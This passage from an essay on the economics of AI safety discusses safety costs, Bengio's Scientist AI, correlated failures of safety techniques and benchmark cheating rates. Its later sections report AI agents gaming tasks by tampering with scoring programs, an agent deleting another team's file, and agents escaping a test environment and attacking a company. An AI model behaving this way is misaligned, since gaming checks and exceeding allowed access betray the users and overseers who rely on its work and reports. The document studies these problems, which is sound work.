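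Canale also tested Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size (α was −0.05), while the effort needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew with an α of 0.48. For flattery of users, α was estimated at 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a value of 1 or more. These results ease the worry that each new model will take much more effort to make safe than the last, but α rose towards 1 among the larger models. Safety methods in general may also become less effective as models grow more capable. Canale compared models of different sizes, not the same task over time, so the results can't show whether experience reduces the effort needed to make models safe.

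### Safer designs and shared failures

The best-known proposal for a safer design is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. Dung and Mai describe it as a system that explains what it observes and answers questions, without pursuing goals in the world. Its world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and its inference engine uses those theories to answer questions and give the probability that each answer is right.

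Suppose someone asks whether a new compound is toxic. The system assigns a 70% probability to one theory, under which the compound has a 90% chance of being toxic. Under the only other theory, the chance is 20%. The system would output 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20%, or 69%. It would not order the ingredients or run the experiment. Bengio hopes that a system with no goals of its own would have no reason to deceive people or seek power.

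The long-term plan is to train such a system from scratch, so a developer would have to set aside much of its investment in current methods. Scientist AI is a safer design only for customers who want answers. A developer that offered it to customers who want an agent to do the work for them would lose their business, so choosing it for that market would amount to restraint.

Bengio's group also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and the developer would block actions above some limit. Developers could add this safety technique without giving up their agents. Dung and Mai think it will take substantial research to find out whether Scientist AI can work with today's training methods, so its safety tax is still unknown. Like the first solar cells, it may need early buyers with unusual needs,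 perhaps hospitals or regulators that want reliable probabilities and wouldn't let an AI act alone anyway.

Expensive designs could be worth supporting because cheap techniques may all fail at once. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability, and tentatively concluded that many techniques share the same weaknesses. Cheap techniques that fit easily into current training tend to fail under the same conditions, while more expensive techniques that depart from it tend not to.

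They illustrate this with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

This changes what an early mover should pay for. Suppose three cheap techniques cost 1 each and all fail in the same 10% of cases, while an expensive one costs 8 and fails independently in 20% of cases. A developer that buys all three cheap techniques spends 3 and still faces a 10% risk. One that buys a cheap technique and the expensive one spends 9 and faces a 2% risk. Lowering the cost of the cheap techniques would save developers money but leave the risk at 10%. Research that cut the cost of the expensive one from 8 to 2 would let a developer reach the 2% risk for a total of 3, the same as buying all three cheap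 techniques.

### Adoption by later developers

Research groups use safety tools that others have released. Sun et al. and Xie et al. both used Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta lets anyone download, to judge their models' answers. Tice et al. took their later training data from OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and that data included 150,000 safety examples from three public collections. The institute's researchers had helped create all three collections, so the institute's use of them isn't evidence that they spread to other groups, but Tice et al. got the examples without paying to create them.

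Commercial developers are a harder test because they have more to lose from a safety tax. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model whose parameters anyone can download. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek had given R1 a second stage of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and harmless. So a later developer had adopted a version of feedback training, although Chinese rules on harmful content gave it another reason to do so. Even with this training, several studies cited by Huang and colleagues found R1's safety unsatisfactory.

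Outsiders can make an open-weight model safer after its release. Sun and colleagues, who include researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, applied their method to the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The share of safe answers on one test rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. But the researchers needed 1,024 chips, which few of R1's users could afford.

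Later developers can also match earlier ones on safety. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Huawei researchers compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were two open-weight models from OpenAI and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers credit the models' ability to reason and check themselves, which developers already want for commercial reasons.

But an open-weight model may not stay safe. The Huawei researchers warn that further training can weaken its safety, as can distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. In Huang's experiment, training s1.1-32B to reason also weakened its safety. A company that downloads a safe model and adapts it may therefore have to pay for safety again, unlike a household that buys a solar panel and gets the full benefit of earlier progress.

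Later developers also have trouble telling which techniques are worth copying. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked a small sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent test of its main claim. A company that relies on such papers may have to repeat the experiments, which reduces the saving from copying. Navaie proposes stricter standards of evidence but describes a first-mover disadvantage, because a group that documents its work more thoroughly than its rivals bears the cost alone.

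### Cheating rates and the limits of cost as an explanation

AI developers' products differ in safety more than we would expect if all developers could copy the same techniques and cared only about the techniques' price. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test, which covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The table gives some of the results, including several from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

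| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Various | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |

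Small differences in the table mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The results also depend on the tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

Differences between models from the same company are the best evidence that cost isn't the whole explanation. Google can presumably use the same techniques on all its models, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Cost may explain part of this gap. Developers build Flash models to be quick and cheap, so the same safety work takes a larger share of the budget. But Gemini 3.8 Flash is also from an earlier generation and had different training. Anthropic's cheating rate fell by more than two-thirds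 between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which could reflect cheaper techniques, more effort or a change in training. The tracker has no figures on what any developer spent.

A safety measure can be almost free and still work much better on some models than on others. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and added instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% on average, but eight models still cheated, and four cheated more than they had without the instructions. Adding a few sentences costs about the same for every model, so the different results must come from the models themselves. A developer therefore can't count on a technique making its model as safe as it made a rival's.

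Companies also seem to have different priorities. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, but they cheated more often than OpenAI's. A company that does well on one safety test and badly on another is evidently willing to put resources into some kinds of safety.

Developers should want to fix cheating for commercial reasons, because it can harm their customers. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Despite this incentive, some companies sell agents that cheated in more than half of their runs. OpenAI had another reason to act after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By December OpenAI had the four lowest cheating rates in the test, and embarrassment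 may have contributed as much as any fall in the cost of safety.
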